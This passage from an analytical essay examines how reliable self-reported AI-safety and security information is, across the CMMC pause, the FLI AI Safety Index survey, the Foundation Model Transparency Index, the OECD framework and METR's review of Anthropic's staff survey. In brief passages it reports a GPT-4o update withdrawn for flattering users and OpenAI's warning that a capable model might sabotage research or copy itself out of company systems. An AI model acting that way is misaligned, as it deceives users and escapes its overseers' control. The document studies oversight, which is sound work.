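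On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and ordered a 60-day review of the whole programme. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the change removed costly bureaucracy without weakening the focus on cybersecurity (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Officials also had to remove requirements for outside assessment from contracts that already contained them, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

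Contractors sent in more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, and firms facing a large bill had the most reason to write. Universities that do defence research asked for more flexible requirements and more help from the department's experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). But Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

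Davies has also criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair objection to any check done every three years, because a firm can pass and then neglect its security. But it applies equally to self-scores, and MORSECORP left its score unchanged for more than two years.

In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of checks by its own staff. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) points out that enforcement now depends more on whether contractors score themselves accurately, since a signed affirmation is a statement to the government. For most firms, the database will again hold a score that the department's own rules treat with low confidence.

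## The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire to AI companies

AI developers have no equivalent of the fixed list of 110 requirements that defence contractors score themselves against, so anyone comparing the developers' safety practices has to decide what to ask. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers from A to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Most of the evidence for the grades comes from public documents, and a survey of the companies fills some of the gaps.

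The July 2026 index is the fourth edition. New editions appear about twice a year, but in early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition as the latest.

### How the survey works

The institute e-mailed the survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. Its questions fall into four blocks:

| Block | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Can employees report concerns anonymously? |
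| External testing before release | 7 | How much access to the model did outside testers get? |
| Use of new models inside the company | 3 | Did outside tests come before or after broad internal use? |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | How far has the company implemented its safety framework? |

That makes 35 questions, though the form's introduction counts 34 because a heading gives the second block six.

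Most of the questions are multiple choice, with text boxes for explanations. Companies may skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient to answer. Each company gets a link that colleagues can share, so several people can fill in the form together. The institute asks companies to leave out confidential information, because it publishes all the answers in full after the experts finish grading.

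The respondent may therefore be one policy officer or a dozen specialists whose work a lawyer then checks. The index does not name the people who answered, and, unlike Leapfrog's hospital survey, the form does not require an executive to affirm that the answers are true. Sharing the questions among staff may make the answers better informed, as with the HR questionnaires that managers passed on to specialists, but each company still submits only one set of answers.

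Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, sorted it into grading sheets in which they highlighted the survey answers, and gave the panel both the sheets and the survey results. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged these grades within each area and then across the six areas. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any one answer affected a company's result.

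### Which companies answered

Five of the nine companies replied. The scores below use the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Answered the 2026 survey | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
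| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | not included | 0.33 |

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the winter edition, according to Fortune (2025). In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) presented the participation of five leading companies as a first and a win for transparency. The number has not grown since. xAI answered in the winter but not in the summer, when Meta apparently answered instead.

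All five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Those that answered averaged 1.83, and those that did not averaged 0.58. The gap could arise because developers with better practices are more willing to describe them. It could also come from the grading, since answering the survey gives the experts more to credit and is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

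The grades for "current harms" help to separate the two explanations, because they depend on safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military work, which the survey asks almost nothing about. The companies that answered average about 1.8 in this area and the others about 0.6, much the same gap as in the overall scores. If answering helped companies only by supplying evidence, the gap should mostly disappear here. This suggests that the developers that don't answer do differ from those that do, as the hospitals that declined to report to Leapfrog did. The evidence is limited, however, because there are only nine companies, and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta.

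The fall in xAI's score is weaker evidence about the effect of not answering. The company lost 0.52 points after it stopped taking part, but DeepSeek, which apparently answered neither time, lost 0.55. The experts also had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors.

The institute's rules discourage silence. For example, the institute gives a whistleblowing policy zero points on any item it has no information about. An honest company with gaps in its policy therefore usually has more to gain from answering than a hospital with gaps in its safety programme once had. But a company can also get credit for taking part while skipping the awkward questions.

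Some companies may leave the questionnaire unanswered for reasons that have little to do with their practices. Another of the ten indicators is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A developer that opposes such a ban may see little reason to help the institute grade it. A company may also have nobody assigned to fill in questionnaires. Readers can't tell from the index whether a company had one of these reasons or wanted to hide something.

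### When is a safety framework "fully implemented"?

The survey asks each company to choose the highest option that accurately describes its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute received these answers:

| Company | Answer | What the option means |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | All the policies, processes and safeguards in the framework are operational |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Most of them are |
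| Meta | Substantially implemented | Most of them are |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | The company has published a framework, with no minimum share in operation |
| Z.ai | No framework published | |

The companies may have applied different standards, so their answers don't reliably rank Google DeepMind first and OpenAI fourth. Google DeepMind said it had implemented everything "as required by the policy and the risks we have detected". Safety frameworks typically set thresholds, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. A company whose models have not crossed a threshold can regard the corresponding safeguards as not yet required, while another company might count them as unfinished work.

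Suppose a company's framework contains 20 measures, of which 12 apply to current models. The company has all 12 in place, along with 2 of the 8 that more capable models would need. It has tested 9 of these 14 measures under realistic conditions.

| What the respondent counts | Measures in place | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that current models require | 12 of 12 | Fully implemented |
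| All measures in the framework | 14 of 20 | Substantially implemented |
| All measures, if tested | 9 of 20 | Implementation in progress |

The company's practice is the same in all three rows. The person filling in the form may not notice that they had a choice.

The frameworks also differ in how much they promise and how precisely. A company that promises little can fulfil its promises sooner, and vague promises are easier to count as fulfilled. The experts complained that the frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. They gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−, which is a different order from the one the survey answers suggest. The two orders don't contradict each other, because the experts mainly judged what the companies promise and the survey covered how much of it is in operation.

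A company's answers also depend on when it responds. Google DeepMind had just published version 3.1 of its framework when it answered. If a company adds demanding requirements to its framework, its honest answer may have to change from "fully" back to "in progress", even though its safety practices are improving.

The Institute asks companies that choose "substantially implemented" to name what is missing and say when they expect to finish it. Neither Anthropic nor Meta did so in its published answer. Without a list of what is missing, readers can't tell whether "most" means 11 of 20 measures or 19 of 20.

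Another question in the same block lists five elements of an emergency plan, such as a rehearsal in the past 12 months and the tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. One company ticked all five and gave no further detail. OpenAI ticked "Other" and wrote several paragraphs describing its formal response plans, its staff on call, and its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. A reader who counted ticks would give OpenAI none of the five, although it was the only one of the two to describe an actual case.

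The institute could reduce this problem by listing each commitment in a company's framework and asking for its status and a supporting document, much as assessors go through the 110 security requirements one by one. It could also give every respondent the same description of an imaginary company, which survey researchers call an anchoring vignette, and ask them to classify that company's framework. If Google DeepMind called the framework fully implemented and OpenAI called it in progress, readers would know that the two companies use the words differently.

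### Which model, and which testers?

The questions on external testing cover each company's most capable public model, but the form then lists models that several companies had already replaced, such as GPT-5 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. The list leaves out Mistral, which was new to the index, so the institute probably copied the list from the winter form.

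The larger companies did not follow the list. OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.5, Anthropic referred to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, and Google DeepMind labelled several answers as applying to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai named no model and answered only that it had commissioned no external testing. The institute entered this answer under GLM-5 in its grading sheet, but a respondent who followed the list would have been describing GLM-4.6.

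The grading sheets combine the survey answers with the companies' own documents:

| Company | Outside testers | Greatest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six organisations, including the US and British governments' AI institutes | A version trained to help with any request, without filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among others | Safety filters switched off | 2 to 3 weeks |
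| Meta | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular | A version trained to help with any request, without filters | Not stated |
| Anthropic | The British government's AI Security Institute | An unreleased version of the model | Not stated |
| Z.ai | None | | |

The form defines "independent", the more difficult word in the question, as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered "yes" and named six main organisations. In its next answer, it reported that only three had no financial ties to it: the two government institutes and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It also disclosed that METR had not tested GPT-5.5 directly, because it lacked the capacity. So only two of the six, the government institutes, both tested the model and met the form's definition of independence.

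Even that depends on what counts as a tie. OpenAI answered "yes". It gives its testers free credits for using its models, but said that neither it nor the testers regard these as a financial incentive. A stricter respondent might have counted the credits and answered "no". Google DeepMind also answered "yes", but said that it pays for evaluations and has measures to keep payment from depending on the conclusions. This is a sensible precaution, but a paid tester still has a financial tie under the form's definition. Z.ai's "no" may mean that nobody outside the company tested its model, or that all the outside testers had ties to the company.

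Companies also control much of what testers publish. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, and OpenAI has the final say on its own report on the model. Google DeepMind likewise publishes its own summary of the findings. OpenAI pointed out that METR had published one of its earlier reviews and had said that OpenAI's redactions did not change the conclusions.

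### Whistleblowing policies and what happened to whistleblowers

The 16 questions about whistleblowing, nearly half of the total, are all about rules, such as who may report a concern, to whom, and what forms of retaliation the company forbids. None asks how many reports employees made in the past year or what happened to those reports. As with the hospitals' protocols for hand hygiene, a company can answer every question truthfully without revealing whether anyone uses the policy.

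The institute used the answers and public documents to score each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The grading sheets also record how companies have treated employees who spoke out, based mostly on press reports.

| Company | Policy score | Recent outside evidence in the grading sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No publicly reported case of retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | An engineer claims he lost his job for protesting against military work, which Google disputes |
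| OpenAI | 5.4 | The company dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
| Meta | 4.7 | An arbitration ruling that Meta sought bars a former director from promoting her memoir |
| xAI | 1.0 | Employees leaked documents about a project that recorded their faces |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | In 2021 it dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
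| Mistral | 0.5 | No publicly reported case |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 | No publicly reported case |

The first four policies score within about one point of each other, but the companies' records look quite different. In the clearest case, former Meta director Sarah Wynn-Williams signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The experts judged the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud to be inconsistent with their policies.

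That judgement is stronger than some of the evidence supports. The engineer's claim is only an allegation. Another Google employee accused the company of retaliating against her for whistleblowing, but a judge dismissed her claims. OpenAI fired the executive after she objected, but not necessarily because she objected. Google also has far more employees than Anthropic, so more people might bring a claim. A company with no known cases may treat its critics well, or its employees may be too afraid to speak or unable to interest a journalist. DeepSeek and Z.ai, for example, have no reported cases but the worst policy scores.

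A company's score on a specific question can predict its conduct better than its overall score. One of the 29 items asks whether a company states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop employees from reporting safety concerns. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 9 on it, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. Meta's zero fits its treatment of Wynn-Williams, though it may only mean that the institute found no such statement. Meta's average of 4.7 hides this weakness because the company has good rules on other matters, such as protecting the identity of people who report concerns.

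OpenAI's answers show that companies do not always tick every favorable option. The form lists five kinds of concern that a policy might cover, and OpenAI ticked all but misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or other outsiders. The institute gave OpenAI 2 out of 10 on the related item. OpenAI also did not tick former employees as protected from retaliation. Outsiders can check these omissions fairly easily because OpenAI publishes its policy. Meta makes its main policy available only to its own personnel, so outsiders have to rely on Meta's summary.

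Some of the scores may also be out of date. Google DeepMind chose "No changes since last year", which let it skip the remaining questions, so its score is presumably based on older answers. For xAI, the institute used the answers from the winter survey.

Figures on how a whistleblowing policy is used would be more informative than further questions about its wording. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. All nine AI developers scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, including how quickly they investigate concerns and how often employees report retaliation. The institute also considers it good practice to publish an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would add many employees' answers to the company's single official one.

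### Errors after the company has answered

Publication errors can change a company's answer. Someone at the institute almost certainly pasted Google DeepMind's answer into OpenAI's column of the published table. As a result, OpenAI appears to say that it modified its latest model after the final safety tests. The explanation beside that answer is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and the same text appears word for word in Google DeepMind's column. According to the grading sheet, OpenAI released the version it had tested. A reader who looked only at the ticked option would form a false and damaging belief about OpenAI.

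Google DeepMind ticked the option for developers that modify a model after testing and describe every change in its documentation. But it added that there had been very minor changes and that "this was not mentioned in the model card summary for 3.1 Pro". The less flattering option, that the company had not described its modifications, seems more accurate for that model. Google DeepMind justified its choice by treating the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship, and it had described the changes to that model in a fuller report. The institute kept the ticked option in its grading sheet for Gemini 3.1 Pro but dropped the explanation, so the sheet records a disclosure that the company itself said it had not made.

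The reverse happened with the question about safety frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", but the grading sheet on voluntary commitments lists its framework as "in progress". That entry may be left over from the winter. The expert panel also received the survey results, so a careful panelist could have noticed the conflict, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

The form also created an error. When OpenAI typed its explanation of the testers' independence into a text box, the software automatically selected the option stating that one or more testers had ties to the company. OpenAI noticed and added a note. Another respondent might have missed the error, and an analyst counting the selected options would then have recorded ties that the respondent had not meant to report.

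These errors arise after the respondent has answered, when somebody copies or shortens an answer, so they don't fit neatly into the model of reporting bias and random error, which describes what the respondent says. A household survey with thousands of respondents can tolerate a few such mistakes, because each barely moves the average. But an index with five respondents reports on each by name, so a single misplaced cell can misrepresent a company. Readers can find these mistakes more easily because the published grading sheets link to each company's response, which they can compare with the table.

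### Why unflattering answers are worth more

The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. The experts' judgement doesn't remove these problems, because they can decide that a claimed practice is inadequate but cannot find out whether it exists.

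Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the survey as a supplement to public policies, research and reporting. That is a reasonable role, and the survey has produced facts that would otherwise be hard to find. OpenAI disclosed that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. It also said it had not tested what GPT-5.5 could do after extra training on dangerous tasks, arguing that this was unnecessary because it does not release the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Z.ai admitted it had commissioned no external tests.

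OpenAI reported that outsiders finished their pre-release tests of its model only after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company were already using it for normal work. Meta reported that its external tests came before broad internal deployment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order.

OpenAI's answer matters because a model can do harm before it is released to the public. In the same survey, the company wrote that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company's systems. It said it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of such behavior. If outside testers finish late, the company has to rely mainly on its own tests and monitoring during the first weeks of internal use.

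An answer like this deserves more trust than a flattering one, because a company has little reason to invent it. Suppose that half of all developers finish external tests before broad internal use and half afterwards, and that they answer as follows (the percentages are invented):

| | Says "after" | Says "before" | Skips the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that really finish afterwards | 40% | 30% | 30% |
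| Developers that really finish before | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Share of those giving this answer that really finish afterwards | 95% | 28% | 60% |

The last row divides the first figure in each column by the sum of the two. Under these assumptions, an answer of "after" is almost conclusive evidence of late testing, and a skipped question is only weak evidence of it. More than a quarter of the companies that answer "before" finished afterwards. The exact numbers don't matter much, as long as few companies claim to have done worse than they did.

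The answer is still open to interpretation because the option refers to when the tests were completed. OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates, so some testers may have started, and even found the main problems, before most employees had access. Asking for the dates when testing and internal use began would settle this, and a company could support its answer with access logs.

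OpenAI's candour also drew criticism from the index, which faults the company for testing late and recommends that it evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind received that recommendation, although neither had said when its tests took place. The index calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing, overlooking Meta's more favourable answer. The damage to OpenAI's grade was probably small, since the index ranks it first for risk assessment. But a company that compares these results before the next survey may conclude that it is safer to leave the question blank.

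## Company-written reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the OECD

When a company ignores the Future of Life Institute's survey, its answers stay blank. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much AI developers tell the public about their models. If an important developer declines to describe its own practices, the researchers instead write the description from public documents. The December 2025 edition therefore contains seven reports that companies wrote and six that the researchers wrote, all covering the same 100 items.

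### How the researchers made the index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 indicators, each worth one point, into three parts.

| Part | Indicators | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | What went into the model | How much computing power did the final training run use? |
| Model | 30 | The model itself | Did the developer publish tests of the model's risks when it released the model? |
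| Downstream | 36 | The model in use | Does the developer publish a whistleblower protection policy? |

The Index awards points for disclosure, so a company can earn the point for its whistleblower policy only by publishing it, whether the policy is strong or weak. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

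In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports and had four weeks, or up to six on request. The researchers wrote reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, are not in the index. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

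The researchers wrote six of the reports themselves. They and an AI agent each searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. On average, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. The reports combine both sets of findings, but outsiders can evidently overlook a good deal of public information.

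Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. If each had awarded points to a random 41% of the indicators, they would have agreed only about 52% of the time, so they clearly applied similar standards. But because both read the same report, their agreement is no evidence that the report was accurate.

Companies could also dispute their scores. The researchers sent all 13 companies their draft results, and many replied with long e-mail exchanges or asked for meetings. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. Some of this increase came from new information. The process may also push scores too high, because companies have much more reason to dispute a missing point than to report one they did not deserve. For example, if the scorers wrongly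 withheld five points and wrongly awarded five others, the total would be correct at first, but it would end up five points too high if the company successfully disputed only the withheld points.

### Why the gap between the two groups is hard to interpret

The final scores were:

| Company wrote the report | Score | Researchers wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
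| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Mean** | **54.1** | **Mean** | **25.0** |

The gap of 29 points is not good evidence that companies describe themselves too favourably, or that companies willing to write a report are unusually candid, because the two groups differ in several ways at once.

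First, the companies chose whether to write a report, which creates a selection effect like the one Hill found among working men. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that outsiders could score without the company's help, because they depend on something the public can see, such as the model's terms of use or its weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. All 13 companies earned the points for terms of use and for a log of changes to the model, so the whole difference comes from the other four indicators, where the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. Four indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but the companies that wrote reports seem to have been more open to begin with.

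Their customers may be part of the reason. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more use for details about training data than a person chatting with an app does. All four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) wrote their own reports. Without these four developers, the company-written reports average 35.7, and the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11.

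A company that declines one questionnaire is not necessarily secretive in general, because the decision to report also depends on who is asking. Anthropic did not write a report for the index but answered the Future of Life Institute's survey the following spring. xAI did not write a report for the index either, but it answered the institute's winter survey.

Companies also know things that outsiders don't. The index covers, for example, the organisation chart of the teams that build the model, which few companies would otherwise publish. Companies with researcher-written reports earned about a quarter as many points as the others on upstream indicators, where much of the information is internal, and just over half as many on the model and downstream indicators.

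Finally, a company has reason to present its information well. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer follows the samples' format. IBM also advertises its models as trustworthy, so a high score helps it sell them. This doesn't make IBM's answers false, but part of its score of 95 may reflect the care it took to meet the scoring rules. An equally open company that took less care might score lower.

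### Scoring the same company from both kinds of report

The researchers could separate these explanations by also writing their own reports on the seven companies, before reading what the companies had written. The published gap would then split into two parts:

gap in scores = gap if researchers had written every report + average points companies gained by writing their own

The first part is the selection effect. If the researchers' reports on the seven companies averaged 40, for instance, selection would account for 15 of the 29 points and authorship for the other 14. To split the second part between inside knowledge and favourable presentation, someone would have to ask for evidence supporting a random sample of the companies' extra disclosures.

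Earlier editions come close to the first step. The researchers compiled all the information in 2023, and the companies wrote their own reports in 2024, on the same 100 indicators. The figures that Wan and colleagues give imply these scores:

| Company | 2023, researchers' report | 2024, company's report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | +15 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | +7 |
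| Meta | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | +1 |

The average increase is 11.6 points. Some of it may not be due to who wrote the report, since companies could have published more during the months in between. If authorship had about the same effect in 2025, it would explain 12 of the 29 points, and selection would explain the other 17. This is only a rough estimate, because the 2025 indicators were different and the effect varied so much between companies.

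### What the public gained, and why the average fell

In their reports, developers disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. New information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

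The 2025 edition also seems to have prompted disclosures about security. An earlier study examined 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a promise to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise. In the 2025 index, which covers a somewhat different set of companies, 8 of 13 described their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. A published claim is useful even if nobody has checked it, because an employee or a customer who knows it is false can contradict it.

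The average score nevertheless fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, any clear description of several capabilities used to earn a point, but the company must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

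The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5. Scores in both editions can be worked out from the paper for eight of the nine returning companies. Their average fell from 52.9 to 47.1, about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Even that smaller fall reflects changes in both the companies' behavior and the indicators.

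Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it used for training. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, collects company-written reports without scoring them. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, at the G7's request, the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code.

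Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The form had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered how organisations identify risks, secure their systems, publish information about them, govern themselves and handle incidents, label AI-generated content, invest in safety research, and benefit society. Answers were free text with no length limit, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Of 24 organisations, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on particular models. A safeguard may therefore appear in one report but not in another only because the two organisations understood the question differently.

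The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), is based on the first 20 reports. The round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

These organisations also selected themselves. Nine of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied were Japanese, perhaps because the G7 launched the process under Japan's leadership. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose motives depended on whom they wanted to reach. Those writing for international bodies, for example, wanted to be visible in AI governance. Bogen and colleagues add that participants in a University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. An organisation with that objection might report to the OECD but refuse to take part in the transparency index, so the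 two sets of volunteers may differ from each other as well as from the companies that report to neither.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version, announced at a G7 ministers' meeting, that it hoped would attract smaller firms in particular (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, which makes the answers easier to count. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, reports that 31 organisations submitted reports between June and September. The next full analysis will draw on reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

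The first detailed findings concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers or company databases. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from 1 December 2026, counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life. Only 8 described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that the agent can reach. The others may not do this, or may do it but not have mentioned it.

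The figure of 20 out of 26, or 77%, is also weak evidence about organisations that did not report. Suppose 100 organisations were building or deploying agents and only these 26 reported. The true share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 74 had such practices, to 94%, if all of them did.

### Does anyone test the answers?

Organisations that report to the OECD must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD lists participants' names and logos on its website but states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

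The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report. But OECD staff do not look for inaccuracies, so somebody else has to find them first, as happened at MORSECORP.

The transparency index involves closer reading, but of a different quality in the answers:

| | Transparency index | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the answers | Two researchers for each indicator | OECD staff |
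| What they check | Whether the answer gives the required detail | Eligibility, completeness and working links |
| Whether they routinely check the answer against internal records | No | No |
| What a company risks | A lower score | Removal from the list |

IBM, for example, told the researchers that its model cost about $10 million to build. The figure is specific enough to earn a point, but the published method includes no step for checking it against IBM's accounts.

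Outsiders can check some answers, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. A few indicators also require the company to publish the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests, and the points for these were among the hardest to earn. Only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for capability tests, only IBM earned the one for risk tests, and no company earned the one for safeguard tests. Outsiders therefore mostly have to take the companies' word for the answers that matter most for safety.

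The index still discourages vague answers more than the OECD's form does, since an organisation can complete that form with general statements. For example, a company cannot earn the index's point for computing power by writing that it takes efficiency seriously. Precise claims are also easier to disprove.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD strengthen its verification. The OECD's rules already allow it to request supporting information that it will not publish, so it could pick a few answers at random from each report and ask for the documents behind them, as Leapfrog does with hospitals. With 31 reports, this would be manageable. The greater difficulty is that participation is voluntary, so the organisations with the least evidence for their answers could stop reporting.

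## Anthropic's staff survey and METR's review of it

The transparency index and the OECD publish companies' answers without seeing the internal material behind them. In the spring of 2026 the evaluator METR saw some of this material at Anthropic while reviewing the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and readers can use METR's review to trace how their answers became one sentence in a public report.

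### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses how likely the company's models are to contribute to several kinds of catastrophe. One danger is automated research. If models could do nearly all the work of AI researchers, progress might become so fast that one government gained overwhelming power, or that people lost control of the models. Anthropic called this risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating that work.

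As a yardstick it used an L4, its grade for entry-level researchers. A model that can't replace the most junior researcher presumably can't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic listed five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved about 21 of 45 |
| First set of internal research tests | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
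| Second set of internal research tests | 0.613, against a limit of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

Anthropic had planned to conclude that the model could not match an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6 on the second set of tests, but Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher. This doesn't show that the model could do the job, because the designer of the tests had set the limit by judgement and many of the tasks were scaled-down versions of real projects. However, Anthropic no longer had a test that ruled the possibility out, so METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the survey as the main support for the company's conclusion.

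Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an L4 within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Respondents also described the model's shortcomings, such as being unable to manage an ambiguous task on its own for a week and not knowing enough about the organisation to set priorities.

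The 16 respondents also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The median was 100%, and the answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of this spread may reflect real differences, since the respondents do different jobs, but it also suggests that people find such effects hard to estimate.

### From 16 answers to one sentence

Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer than "unlikely" to the question about replacing an L4. Anthropic sent those five a direct message asking them to clarify. According to METR, the company had disclosed this in its *System Card* (2026) for the model and explained there that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never said whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

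| Stage | Unlikely (under 50%) | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
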